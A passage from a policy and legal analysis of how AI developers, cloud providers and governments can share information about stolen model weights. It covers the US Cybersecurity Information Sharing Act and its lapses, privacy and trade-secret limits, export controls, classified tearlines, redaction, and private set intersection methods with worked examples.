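The EU's NIS2 directive provides for voluntary reports as well as mandatory ones. A company outside the directive's scope can tell its national response team about a significant incident, an attempted attack or a near-miss. Reporting must not create new duties for the company. The team may deal with mandatory reports first, so a small AI company could have to wait when the team is busy.

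Within the EU, the national response teams exchange information through a common network. Foreign governments and companies can also participate in AIS. Neither the network nor AIS is specific to AI. The September advisory called for sharing with allied nations, but the American AI channels described here are national projects. A developer with offices in London, Dublin and San Francisco should therefore expect to contact at least three authorities, one in each country.

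The most useful international arrangement for dealing with the server itself is the network of 24-hour contact points kept by countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, including the United States, the United Kingdom and most EU members. If the rented server were in the Netherlands, the FBI could ask its Dutch counterpart to have the data preserved for at least 60 days while the FBI prepared a formal request. China and Russia have not joined, so this route probably could not be used to recover a copy that reached a server there.

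### Proposals for a larger exchange

One proposal is an ISAC that admits data-center operators as well as AI developers. It would include smaller cloud companies that run models but are outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it could warn power companies or hospitals that a stolen model might help someone attack them. In the invented case, the same analyst could see both the developer's record of who read the checkpoint and the host's record of the receiving server.

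Like the AI-ISAC, a new body could duplicate existing channels, and the Forum wants policymakers to strengthen those first. Companies can form such a body without the government, as eight American telecommunications firms did in May 2026. Their security chiefs make up the new center's board, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026), and the center builds on earlier cooperation coordinated through CISA. AI developers could do the same, with a small group for urgent warnings and a larger one for routine indicators.

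An AI threat fusion center would go further by putting government and company analysts in one place, where they could compare intelligence with private logs. In the invented case, they could check the agency's list against the developer's egress records directly, which could shorten the case from weeks to an afternoon. But the center would need staff with security clearances, and developers might object to government analysts handling sensitive details of their security.

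The name "fusion center" also has an awkward history because of the centers that American states set up after the attacks of September 2001 to combine information about terrorism. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of their reporting to the Department of Homeland Security and found much of it late or useless. The department had declined to publish nearly a third of the draft reports. An AI center could have the same problem if it had to produce a steady flow of reports while real thefts remained rare.

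Others want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status it now gives to 16 sectors. A designated sector gets a lead agency and a clearer claim to a place in forums such as ANCHOR-CI, a federal council for infrastructure companies. Designation might also clarify which federal reporting rules apply to developers, which gives some companies a reason to oppose it. Others can point out that cloud services and data centers already fall under the information technology sector.

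The US government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, and an ISAC for election offices opened the following year. In early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the ISAC, and the nonprofit organisation that ran it ended its support. Designation helped to create the ISAC quickly but did not keep it running, so an AI-ISAC would be more likely to last if its members paid for it.

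The dispute over CISA is about who should run whatever comes next. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as missing from the project. A month later, experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller, 2026). CISA has dealt with those operators for years, while the Pentagon's technology office has not had the same role. The decline of AIS is a fair argument against giving CISA the job unchanged, but it does not show that another agency would do better.

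CISA still has a role in AI security, since it helps manage Gold Eagle and co-wrote the September advisory. Michael could keep the task force in charge of the protocol and still have every report go to CISA and the FBI at the same time. Otherwise, if a developer told the Pentagon about a stolen model on Saturday, CISA, which warns power companies, might not hear about it until Monday.

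## Legal protection for companies that share

Before a developer warns a rival or a government agency about a theft, its lawyers will ask who could sue over the warning or use it against the company. In the United States, the answer depends largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). Lawyers and journalists often call it "CISA 2015", which is easily confused with CISA, the agency. The Act has lapsed twice, and its current term ends on 11 December 2026.

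### What the Act permits and protects

The Act is part of the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* chapter (2024). It allows a company to monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and another organisation's systems if that organisation consents in writing. A company may also share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with other companies and with the government. The Act defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify, for example, an attacker's method, a security flaw or the data an attacker took, and a defensive measure as a technique for detecting or stopping a threat.

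In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, the developer could monitor the contractor's laptops if the contractor had agreed in writing. It could share the server addresses as indicators and, as a defensive measure, a detection rule for accounts that read a checkpoint without a matching job. It could not break into the rented server to delete the stolen copy. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) exclude from defensive measures anything that damages somebody else's system, or gives access to it, without consent.

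The Act doesn't require anyone to share, and receiving a warning doesn't give a company a new duty to act on it. Companies that share get five kinds of protection.

| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims over monitoring or sharing that followed the Act | Electronic reports to the federal government generally have to go through the Department of Homeland Security |
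| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another investigate or stop a threat | Does not cover boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans |
| Public records | Federal, state and local authorities must withhold shared indicators from public-records requests | A criminal case may still require disclosure |
| Regulators | Governments may not use shared indicators to regulate lawful activity | They may use them to inform new cybersecurity rules |
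| Privilege and trade secrets | Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive either | Does not mention giving it to another company |

The condition on lawsuits could be a problem for the notification system that the Pentagon's Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force. The president can designate a second agency to receive reports with full protection, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but the Act rules out the Defense Department. If the Pentagon ran the system, a developer that reported a theft through it might not be protected from lawsuits over the report. The developer could instead report to Homeland Security, which must pass indicators on to the Pentagon and several other departments. The president could also designate the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the task force.

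The Act partly protects companies against regulators. Federal agencies may use a shared indicator only for listed purposes, which include protecting systems, responding to a specific threat of death, and prosecuting computer fraud, espionage or trade-secret theft. Bringing a consumer-protection case against a developer for poor security is not a listed purpose, which would give a developer some reassurance about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman is one of the task force's leaders. But the FTC could still use its ordinary powers to demand the same facts from the developer, because the Act does not change other duties to provide information, including mandatory reports.

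A developer that sends its lawyers' analysis to a rival could lose privilege over it. The Act's privilege protection covers only information that a company gives to the federal government, although Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* describes it as a way to encourage exchanges between competitors. This risk is another reason to keep legal analysis separate from the technical record.

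Before sharing an indicator, a company has to review it and remove any personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat, or use software that does this. A company that reviews a report but honestly misses an irrelevant name has probably complied.

Recipients must also protect the indicators they receive and obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on them. A Traffic Light Protocol label may therefore carry more legal weight on an indicator than on other information. However, the Act provides no specific remedy against a recipient who ignores the label.

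The Act also leaves existing contracts in force. If a cloud provider has promised a developer confidentiality, the Act may not release it from that promise, so the provider still needs the developer's permission in the contract before it shares records.

### Four reports under the definitions

These protections depend on what a report contains. The U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its data. The definition excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

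| Report | Does the Act cover it? | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Network address of an attacker's server | Yes | Nearby addresses with no link to the attack |
| Pattern of checkpoint reads by a stolen account | Almost certainly | The account owner's name |
| A named employee's behaviour | The method, probably; the name is doubtful | Personal details that do not help anyone detect the threat |
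| Distillation that breaks only terms of service | Probably not | Customer lists |

The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives examples that settle the easier cases, although it is not legally binding. In one, a company reports an IP address that someone appears to be using to test its website for an unpatched flaw. The address of a server that downloaded stolen weights is at least as good an example of a cyber threat indicator. The only difficulty is how many addresses to include. The sample report in the invented case listed a range of 256 addresses. If the intruder used three of them and nothing suggests that the group controls the others, the full range may be more than the developer needs to describe the threat.

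The guidance also gives the example of an engineering company that describes the types of files an intruder seems to have taken, to warn companies with similar assets. A developer that describes which checkpoints an intruder read is doing much the same. The definition also covers the use of a stolen password, because this is a method of defeating a security control. The developer does not have to prove the theft first, because an action that "may" lead to an unauthorised effort is enough. It can also explain how the account is normally used if recipients need this to recognise the attack. The engineer's name wouldn't help them, so the developer should remove it.

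Deciding what to share is harder when the suspect is an employee. At Google, Linwei Ding copied text into a notes program and uploaded it as PDFs. That method would probably count as an indicator because other companies could look for the same steps. His name might have helped a future employer, but the Act protects information needed to describe or identify a threat, and recipients can search their logs for the method without his name. Details such as an employee's job interviews or travel may be even less relevant.

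The danger is greater while the company only suspects the employee. If it has named an innocent person to several potential employers, that person may sue for defamation, and a court would have to decide whether the name was part of an indicator. The company should share the method with other developers and give the name to the police. The Act does not limit lawful reports of suspected crimes, though it leaves some questions of staff privacy unresolved.

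Distillation is the most doubtful case. Suppose a company opens accounts with a developer in its own name, pays its bills and breaches its contract by training a model on the answers. The exclusion for consumer terms might not apply, because a company using an API usually accepts business terms. But the developer would still have to show an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its data, and the customer received the answers it paid for. The two departments note that the definition of a threat excludes authorised activities, even heavy use that happens to cause harm.

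The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 fit the definition better. The operators used fraudulent accounts and replaced them after bans, so Anthropic could argue that they were defeating a security control. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the present definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add definitions for matters such as distillation attacks.

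This uncertainty affects the antitrust exemption in particular. Developers that exchange details of ordinary paying customers may be sharing customer lists, which the exemption does not cover. If they then agree to refuse the same customer, this could look like a boycott. Developers would be safer sharing only the technical signs of a fraudulent campaign and deciding independently which accounts to close. This gap in the definitions may partly explain why doubts about antitrust law reportedly limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared with each other about distillation.

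### What happens when the Act lapses

The Act first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another funding bill on 3 February. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, that renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date and lasted until 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a further stopgap moved the date to 11 December.

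The Act was therefore not in force on about one day in ten between 1 October 2025 and 11 December 2026. Congress later backdated it to cover those days, but a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not have known that Congress would do this.

If the Act lapses, reports that companies have already sent stay protected, because a clause in the U.S. Code keeps the Act in effect for sharing that took place before it expired and for information obtained through that sharing. The Act would still protect a report sent on 10 December, but it would not protect the same report sent on 12 December unless Congress renewed the Act retroactively. In the invented case, the developer's sample report is dated 6 March 2027, 12 weeks after the current expiry date, so the lawyers would first have to check whether the Act was in force.

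Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned that losing these protections could discourage sharing. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* advised companies to review their sharing relationships immediately, and later to prepare for another lapse. Morrison Foerster said that sharing was still allowed but carried more legal risk, especially between private companies.

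There is little evidence so far that sharing has collapsed. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. He runs an established alliance whose members already have rules and working relationships. AI developers are more like the newcomers he is worried about, because they are still building their channels and deciding whether to admit cloud providers and testers.

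### The dispute over renewal

Several bills would extend the Act for about ten years. In November 2026 the most promising route was Section 1706 of the defence policy bill that the House of Representatives had passed. MeriTalk reports that the section would keep the Act in force through 2035, add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's sharing procedures, and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. The government would have to maintain its ability to share indicators in real time and to offer technical help to organisations that use them.

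MeriTalk's description of Section 1706 does not mention a definition of distillation. Renewal through that section might therefore settle how long the protections last without clarifying whether they cover the most doubtful of the four reports.

On 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the section in the final bill. They argued that AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and that defenders' speed depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, also supports long-term renewal. In *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), it argued that repeated short extensions make it harder for industry and government to adapt how they share information to AI threats.

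The main obstacle to a long extension is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul has objected to past efforts by CISA, the agency, to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, blames Paul for blocking any long extension and has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency.

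Paul's concern about government pressure on platforms deserves a debate, but it has little to do with what the Act protects. The Act does not count actions protected by the First Amendment as cybersecurity threats, so it would not protect a report about somebody's lawful speech. Congress could address the pressure on platforms in a separate law, but Paul would then lose the leverage that an expiring law gives him.

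The defence bill offers a way around his committee, because the armed services committees negotiate the final text. But a Senate vote in July to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to its overall funding. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

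On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date. Congress could pass the defence bill by then or add another short extension to a funding bill. If it does neither, the Act could lapse and stay out of force at least until the new Congress meets. Paul would then no longer chair the committee, which would improve the chances of a long renewal. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsors his bill to extend the Act unchanged for ten years.

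### What remains without the Act

Companies shared information about attacks before 2015 and could continue under older rules. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The statement should reassure a developer that wants to send a rival a list of malicious servers.

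The statement is still weaker than the exemption in the Act because it describes how two agencies assess sharing but does not bind courts or prevent a private company from suing. It also drew on broader guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. If the Act lapses, developers should have a lawyer approve a standard report form in advance, with no fields for prices, customers or launch dates.

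Contracts can replace some of the Act's other protections. Members of a sharing group can promise not to sue one another over reports made in good faith, restrict what recipients may do with the information, and agree on who pays if a member breaks the rules. These contracts cannot bind outsiders, so a business whose server appeared on the list by mistake, or an employee whose name somebody forgot to remove, could still sue.

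The federal wiretap and stored-communications laws also contain exceptions relevant to monitoring. The wiretap law lets a communications provider intercept messages on its own service when necessary to protect its rights or property, and generally permits interception if one party to the communication consents. A developer can therefore justify much of its monitoring by telling staff and contractors about it and getting their consent, though some states require every party to consent.

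The stored-communications law is stricter about what a public cloud or email provider may disclose. The provider may disclose the contents of a customer's files if necessary to protect its own rights or property, but that exception may not help when the victim is another company. The law lets the provider give account records, such as sign-in times, to another private company, but the provider generally needs a court order, a subpoena or a specific exception to give them to the government.

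In the invented case, the company renting out the server could therefore tell the developer when the account had signed in, if its contract and privacy law allowed it. It might have to wait for legal process before giving the FBI the same record. While the 2015 Act is in force, it permits companies to share indicators despite conflicting laws, so the company could send the developer or the FBI anything that qualified as one.

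A separate law from 2002 protects some critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give to Homeland Security. The government may not release it in response to public-records requests, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the sender's consent. To qualify, the company has to mark the information and submit it in the required way. An AI developer might find it hard to qualify because the government has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Data on a cloud provider's systems would be more likely to qualify.

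### A council without its old protection

The government has recently reduced some legal protections and proposed others. For years, companies and federal officials discussed threats through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security dismantled it in 2025 and replaced it 15 months later with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

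Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the new charter omits the liability protections companies had valued most. Under CIPAC, executives felt they could discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory risk. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government had to address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

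While it is in force, the 2015 Act would protect a participant who shared an attacker's address with the other companies at an ANCHOR-CI meeting. It would offer much less protection to an executive who explained that her company had postponed a security upgrade because of its cost, since that admission is not clearly a cyber threat indicator and involves information about costs. Such admissions may be the most useful thing other companies hear at the meeting, but without further protection, lawyers will probably advise executives not to make them in group meetings.

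### A proposal to limit liability for 12 months

In November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. The 2015 Act protects a company from claims over its monitoring and reports, but not from claims that poor security allowed the incident. A limit on liability for the incident itself could also protect the company from those claims.

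Agencies can decide not to bring their own cases, but they generally cannot stop customers, investors or state attorneys general from suing. Congress would have to change the law to do that. The value of the proposal would also depend on which companies qualified and whether they had to report promptly in return. If the protection applied whether or not a company reported, it would give companies no reason to report sooner. With a fixed end date, a company that discovered an intrusion shortly before that date would have good reason to report it quickly, but one that discovered an intrusion after it might wait for the government to extend the scheme.

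### Whether immunity helps sharing or protects negligence

Supporters of legal protection point out that a company that warns others takes on risk for their benefit. In the earlier example, a report gave its sender 10 units of loss and 3 of benefit. If 8 of the 10 units were legal risk and the law removed all of it, the sender would gain 1 unit instead of losing 7. Protection also saves time, because a security team doesn't have to wait for a lawyer to assess each report.

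Immunity alone does not seem to be enough to sustain sharing. The Act was in force throughout the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing, so participants evidently left for reasons other than a lack of legal protection. Daniel's account suggests that established groups can keep sharing even when the Act lapses. The Act is probably most useful to companies that have not shared before and whose lawyers are inclined to refuse.

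Critics worry, with some grounds, that immunity protects careless companies at the expense of the people they harm. An earlier bill in the Cyber Policy Portal database would have allowed lawsuits against organisations guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the Act that Congress passed has no such exception. Suppose a developer copies an address wrongly, and other companies block an innocent business for a week. If a court accepted that the developer had otherwise followed the Act, it might have to dismiss the business's claim however careless the developer had been.

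The objection is much weaker for the theft itself. If a developer left a checkpoint in an unprotected store, the Act would not stop investors from suing over that decision. They could obtain the facts from the developer's records through the normal court process, whether or not it had shared an indicator. A broad limit on liability for incidents would be harder to defend, because the developer would have less reason to pay for good security, while hospitals or power companies attacked with the stolen model would suffer the damage.

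Congress could restore the exception for gross negligence, but plaintiffs could then argue gross negligence in every case, and lawyers would go back to checking each report. A better compromise would be to protect prompt, honest reports and leave companies responsible for the failures that led to them. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in the House in November 2026, takes a similar approach to investigations. It would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

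## Keeping secrets while sharing

The 2015 Act protects a company from many lawsuits over a warning it sends, but the company still has to decide what to leave out. A full report on stolen weights could contain personal data, a customer's files, trade secrets, export-controlled technology, classified intelligence and details of the developer's defences. If the company removed all of these, it might have nothing useful left to send.

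### Staff whose accounts are monitored

Under the GDPR, an access log is personal data if someone can link its entries to an employee. An employer can usually justify the log by its legitimate interest in security, but it must tell staff about the monitoring, collect no more than it needs and have a reason for each disclosure. In Germany, the employees' elected works council must also agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require written notice of electronic monitoring, and California lets employees ask what data their employer holds about them.

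Regulators can fine an employer up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches of the GDPR. The employer may also be unable to use its evidence in court. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer rely on records from software that logged every keystroke, because the employer had no concrete suspicion against the employee when it used the software.

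A developer should therefore agree in advance with the works council on what the developer may share after an incident. In the report, it can replace each account name with a random code and keep the list linking codes to names to itself. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that such data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying the person. But recipients may still be able to identify the person if the report adds that the account belonged to the only contractor working on Wednesday's migration.

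### Customers' data at a cloud provider

A cloud provider owes confidentiality to all its customers, including one who turns out to be storing stolen weights. Its contracts usually promise this, and customers can sue over violations of the Stored Communications Act, the US law that limits what providers may disclose. US courts have generally refused to let private litigants subpoena an account's contents from a provider. A developer that sues an unknown thief may therefore get sign-in records from the provider but not the files. The police can get the files with a warrant.

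The provider can share the developer's own data if their contract permits it. For the suspect's account, the developer should ask a narrow question, such as whether the server received more than 50 gigabytes between Thursday and Saturday. The provider can answer from its traffic records without opening any files, if its terms of service and local privacy law allow it.

### Trade secrets

In the United States, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. European law has a similar test. An owner who gives the information to someone with no duty of confidentiality can lose the protection. If a developer emailed rivals a diagram of the system that stores its model weights without a confidentiality agreement, a thief's lawyers could later argue that the design was no longer secret.

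The developer can avoid this by requiring recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement first, marking the secret parts and recording who received them. A Traffic Light Protocol label does not replace that agreement. The law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrecy, so the risk is a weak reason to withhold a whole report. Most warnings can leave out the secrets. For example, a file hash lets a cloud provider search for a stolen checkpoint without revealing its weights.

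### Export controls on weights

The United States enforces no general export control on model weights, and the rule that introduced one is no longer in force. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, created ECCN 4E091, an entry covering the unreleased weights of certain advanced models. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and required a licence for every destination unless an exception applied.

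BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the text was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it. Before sending weights abroad, a developer should still check the current control list to confirm that 4E091 has been removed.

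The November rule regulates computing power. It covers remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026), as well as related software and technology (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Its main threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A thief who only runs a stolen model needs far fewer chips, so the rule is unlikely to expose them.

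Controls on a particular model can return suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. A second letter on 26 June exempted those employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, but did not address exemptions for Fable 5.

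Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. That wording is broad enough to include a theft of weights that hurts nobody, which state law does not require Anthropic to report. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that the department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

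The letter's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that three BIS opinions between 2009 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and that one of Anthropic's customers went to court over the order. The November rule raises a similar question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed such a law, and the bill has not passed into law.

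These controls matter to an investigation because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the US can count as an export. If such a letter arrived while a developer was responding to a theft, the developer might have to remove foreign engineers from the team that day. It should know in advance who could replace them, and share hashes or fingerprints instead of weights. Sharing a description of the intruder's malware is less of a problem, because the US controls on hacking technology exempt information that companies exchange to respond to a cyber incident.

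### Classified intelligence

Officials may share classified intelligence only with people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. A careless disclosure can expose a human source or a wiretap. In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, the agency had learned about the rented servers from a break-in at a law firm. If it told the developer how it had traced them and the explanation leaked, the group would change its methods.

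The usual remedy is an extract that intelligence agencies call a tearline. The analyst writes the classified report and then, below a line, adds a version that omits the sources so that people with a lower clearance, or none, may read it. The developer would receive the address range and the dates to search but nothing about the law firm. The analyst should also state in the extract whether recipients may block the addresses or only search for them, as in the developer's own sample report.

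Cleared staff at the developer can hear more, for example why the agency thinks the group is interested in weights. They are most useful if they can use a briefing to search the logs, so they should include a security engineer as well as an executive. But many AI researchers are not US citizens and generally can't get a clearance, and the engineer may not be allowed to tell colleagues why the search matters. Clearances also take months, but in 2018 the US government gave state election officials one-day access to attend a classified briefing, and it could do the same for a developer under attack.

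*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that these arrangements are not enough, because AI companies and the government still lack a standing, two-way classified channel. Hersman proposes that an AI threat fusion center provide one, with companies sending it sanitised reports of malicious behaviour. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies until 3 October to build partnerships on matters including threat intelligence, staff vetting and data-centre security. Hersman considers the memorandum too focused on cyberattacks, since her main concern is biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, but that focus is an advantage for dealing with weight theft.

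### Details that help the next attacker

Thieves can also learn from a report how to avoid detection. Suppose it says that an alert fired when an account copied more than 500 gigabytes in a day. A thief who compresses a 1-terabyte model 16-fold has only 62.5 gigabytes to send and now knows that sending them will not trigger that alert. Revealing the names of decoy files or the share of answers that a verification server checks would also help thieves avoid detection.

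The sender can avoid this, as the sample report did, by describing what the intruder did without revealing how they were detected. Other developers can then choose their own thresholds. If recipients need to know about a weakness in shared software, the sender should tell the software's maker first and wait until a fix is ready before giving everyone else the details, unless attackers are already using the flaw widely.

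### One record, several versions

A developer can keep one full record of an incident and prepare a separate version for each reader. The table shows how these versions might look for the invented case.

| Fact | Other developers | FBI | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving servers | Address range and dates | The same, with every connection | Left out during the investigation |
| The engineer | "A contractor's account" | Name and telephone number | "A third party's credentials" |
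| The checkpoint | Left out | Model, hashes and dangerous abilities | Whether a model with dangerous abilities is affected |
| The alert | Behaviour, without thresholds | The same; thresholds on request | Left out |
| Amount taken | About 400 gigabytes, possibly a full copy | The same, with the calculation | "We cannot rule out a full copy" |

Building each version from approved entries is safer than blacking out parts of the full record. In 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, President Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document whose blacked-out passages readers could recover by copying and pasting the text. Someone should also read the versions side by side, because a time in one and a job title in another may together identify the engineer.

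A neutral body can hide the sender as well. It receives the report, removes the company's name, gives the case a number and passes questions back and forth. American pilots have reported safety problems this way since 1976. They send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports.

Withholding the sender's name works less well for the Frontier Model Forum's six members, who could often guess it. The body could combine several similar reports before sharing them, but a warning about a theft in progress can't wait. The body would also hold a list of who had been attacked, which would be useful to thieves and which a court could order it to hand over. It should therefore delete its record of who sent each report once recipients have no more questions.

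### Why hashing an address does not hide it

Two developers may want to know whether the same intruder has visited both, without showing each other their lists of suspicious IP addresses. Exchanging hashes of the addresses would not keep them secret, because the older and still common IPv4 system has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. At a billion hashes a second, a rate possible with one graphics card, the recipient could hash them all in 4.3 seconds and match every entry on the list to its address.

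Adding a secret value to each address before hashing keeps outsiders from recovering the addresses by hashing every possible one. The other developer still can, because it needs the same secret to compare the lists. Hashes of checkpoints don't have this problem, because nobody can list all the possible weight files.

### Matching two lists with two secret keys

Private set intersection is a family of methods that let two parties find the entries their lists have in common while hiding the rest. One classic version relies on the fact that the order of two exponents makes no difference:

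(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ (mod p)

Here h is a number computed from an address by a public hash function, a and b are the two developers' secret keys, and p is a large prime number. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. With suitable numbers, nobody can feasibly work out the key from the result.

The exchange goes as follows:

1. Developer A hashes each address on its list, raises the result to the power a and sends the numbers to developer B.
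2. B raises each of A's numbers to the power b and returns them in the same order.
3. B hashes its own addresses, raises the results to the power b and sends them to A.
4. A raises B's numbers to the power a, returns them in the same order and looks for values that appear on both finished lists. B does the same.

The table uses p = 47, a = 3 and b = 5, with small numbers standing in for the hashes.

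| Address | Whose list | Hash | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.7 | A | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 198.51.100.4 | A | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| 203.0.113.7 | B | 2 | 32 | 9 |
| 192.0.2.9 | B | 16 | 6 | 28 |

Both lists contain a 9, so A and B know that they have both seen 203.0.113.7. B has also seen the number 17, but it can't test whether this stands for 198.51.100.4 without A's key. B could try every key in this toy example, but real systems use numbers too large for that to work. At 10,000 of these calculations a second, lists of 10,000 addresses would still take each developer only about two seconds. However, each developer learns how long the other's list is.

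### What private matching cannot do

The method does not check whether the lists are genuine, so B could fill its list with addresses it has never seen to find out which of them A is investigating. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, note that this weakness remains even in versions designed to withstand cheating. Limiting the length and number of lists would reduce the risk. With 10,000 entries, B could test only about one IPv4 address in 430,000, though it could choose likely ones. An auditor could also check a sample of entries against B's logs.

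The method also finds only exact matches. In the invented case, the tester's unknown address and the address of the server that received the weights were in the same range but may have been different, so the method could have missed the connection. The companies could add the range to their lists as a separate entry, but this would produce more accidental matches between honest customers of the same hosting company.

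Behaviour is even harder to match privately, because companies describe it in different words. One company may record "read a checkpoint, then created a storage area" and another "bulk model access followed by staging". These descriptions produce different hashes even if they refer to the same intruder. Companies could agree on a code for each technique, but codes for common techniques would match constantly, and very specific codes would almost never match. Private matching is therefore best for deciding whom to call, and people then have to compare what they saw.

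### A test with Canadian universities

Private matching can also work for larger groups. In the method that Arpaci and colleagues propose, a central computer learns only when at least a set number of members have seen the same address, and those members then learn which address it is. With a threshold of three, each member turns the address into two secret numbers, c₁ and c₂, using a key that all the members share but the central computer does not. Member number i then sends in the value

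yᵢ = c₁i + c₂i²

If members 1, 2 and 3 have the same address, their values y₁, y₂ and y₃ satisfy 3y₁ − 3y₂ + y₃ = 0. For example, if c₁ is 4 and c₂ is 1, the values are 5, 12 and 21, and 15 − 36 + 21 = 0. If member 3 had a different address, the sum would almost certainly not be zero. Two values alone reveal nothing about the address. The members place their values in tables at positions that depend on the address, so the central computer only has to compare values at the same position.

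The researchers tested this on a week of real network logs from November 2023, collected from 54 Canadian research and educational institutions. The logs came from a security programme run by CANARIE, which provides the institutions' internet connections. Every hour, the software looked for outside addresses that had contacted at least three of the institutions. On average, 33 institutions took part and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. Matching took 170 seconds on average and 438 at most, on a server with 80 processor cores. The best earlier method would have needed days.

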